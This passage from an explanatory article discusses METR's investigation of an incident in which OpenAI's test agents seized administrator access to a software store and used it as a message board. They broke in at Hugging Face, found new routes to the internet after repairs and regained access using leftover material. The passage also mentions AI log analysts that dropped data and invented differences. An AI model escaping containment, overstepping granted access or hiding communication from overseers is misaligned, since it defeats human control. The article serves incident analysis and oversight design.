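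An experiment might have helped to settle this, but OpenAI had shut down the main model involved and locked it away, so METR couldn't run it again under different conditions. Locking it away was a sensible precaution, but containing a fault can make its cause harder to establish. A company that switches off a faulty invoice agent should keep a copy that it can test with payments disabled.

METR relied on AI to read the logs, which introduced more errors. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of logs. Together they wrote well over a thousand pages, more than three people could check. METR expects that other mistakes remain.

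The agreement with OpenAI also limited what METR examined. METR did not assess how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where noted. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted the access and independence that US transport accident investigators have. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside researchers to lead or review such investigations and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

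### When correction fails

Finding a problem doesn't help if nobody acts on it. On 27 June, a day after OpenAI's agents first gained administrator access to the software store, a security tool raised an alert. Staff investigated and correctly traced the activity to the cybersecurity test. They also saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. The break-in at Hugging Face happened two weeks later.

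The agents continued until the store crashed on 4 July. Staff who responded took the store offline after finding that the agents had taken control of it. Even then, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how significant the messages between agents were. The company accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

An error can still do harm after its source is known. A clerk at an invoice company, for example, might record a strange payment as "explained" just because she knows which supplier it came from. Each finding should have a named owner and a date by which that person must fix the cause or write down why it can stay. The company can then count how many findings are still open after a month.

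Repairs can also miss the cause. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI blocked the routes its agents had used, and on 7 July it resumed the tests. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again by another route. They still had impossible tasks, and some ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board was in use. On 19 July, agents running on a different model used material left over from the earlier episodes to regain administrator access. Later that month OpenAI thought it had shut down every model in the family, but it found another copy on 29 July.

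Other repairs create new errors. Suppose the company finds 100 invoices like the one from September, each for $1,200 with only $200 paid, and tells the agent to process them again correctly. The agent pays $1,200 each time instead of the missing $1,000, so the company overpays by $20,000. Corrections therefore need checking like any other work, and they are usually few enough for the clerk to inspect them all before any payment goes out.

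The rarer the fault was, the longer a reviewer must watch the repaired process. If the fault affected every invoice from one supplier, a few correct payments to that supplier are good evidence that the repair worked. If it affected 2% of invoices, the reviewer needs to see about 150 correct ones in a row, by the rule of three. A day without errors after restarting the agent is weak evidence if no difficult invoices arrived.

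A quicker test is to run the old failures through the new control. OpenAI did this with a system in which a second model reviews an agent's risky actions before the agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested from the incident. This is useful evidence about how the system would handle a repeat of the same attack, but agents that found a second route in July might well find a third. The company should therefore also test the system on new cases and on ordinary work that it should allow.

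Finally, a company may correct the wrong thing by blaming the person closest to the error. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone", from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, for people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The colleague who approved September's payments could easily be blamed in this way, although he saw only a list of names and amounts. Disciplining him would not fix the approval screen, the agent's instructions or the supplier's confusing layout.

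Passi and Singh recommend that organisations define in advance what counts as an incident and who can demand an independent review. Incidents would include security breaches and work that reached its result by an unsound method. They also want organisations to give oversight dedicated time, training and staff instead of adding it to a full workload. At the invoice company, this means giving the clerk time away from her 500 monthly inspections to trace any fault she finds, and letting her hold payments while she does so. If only her manager can hold payments, the manager should share responsibility for any that go out after she reports the fault.
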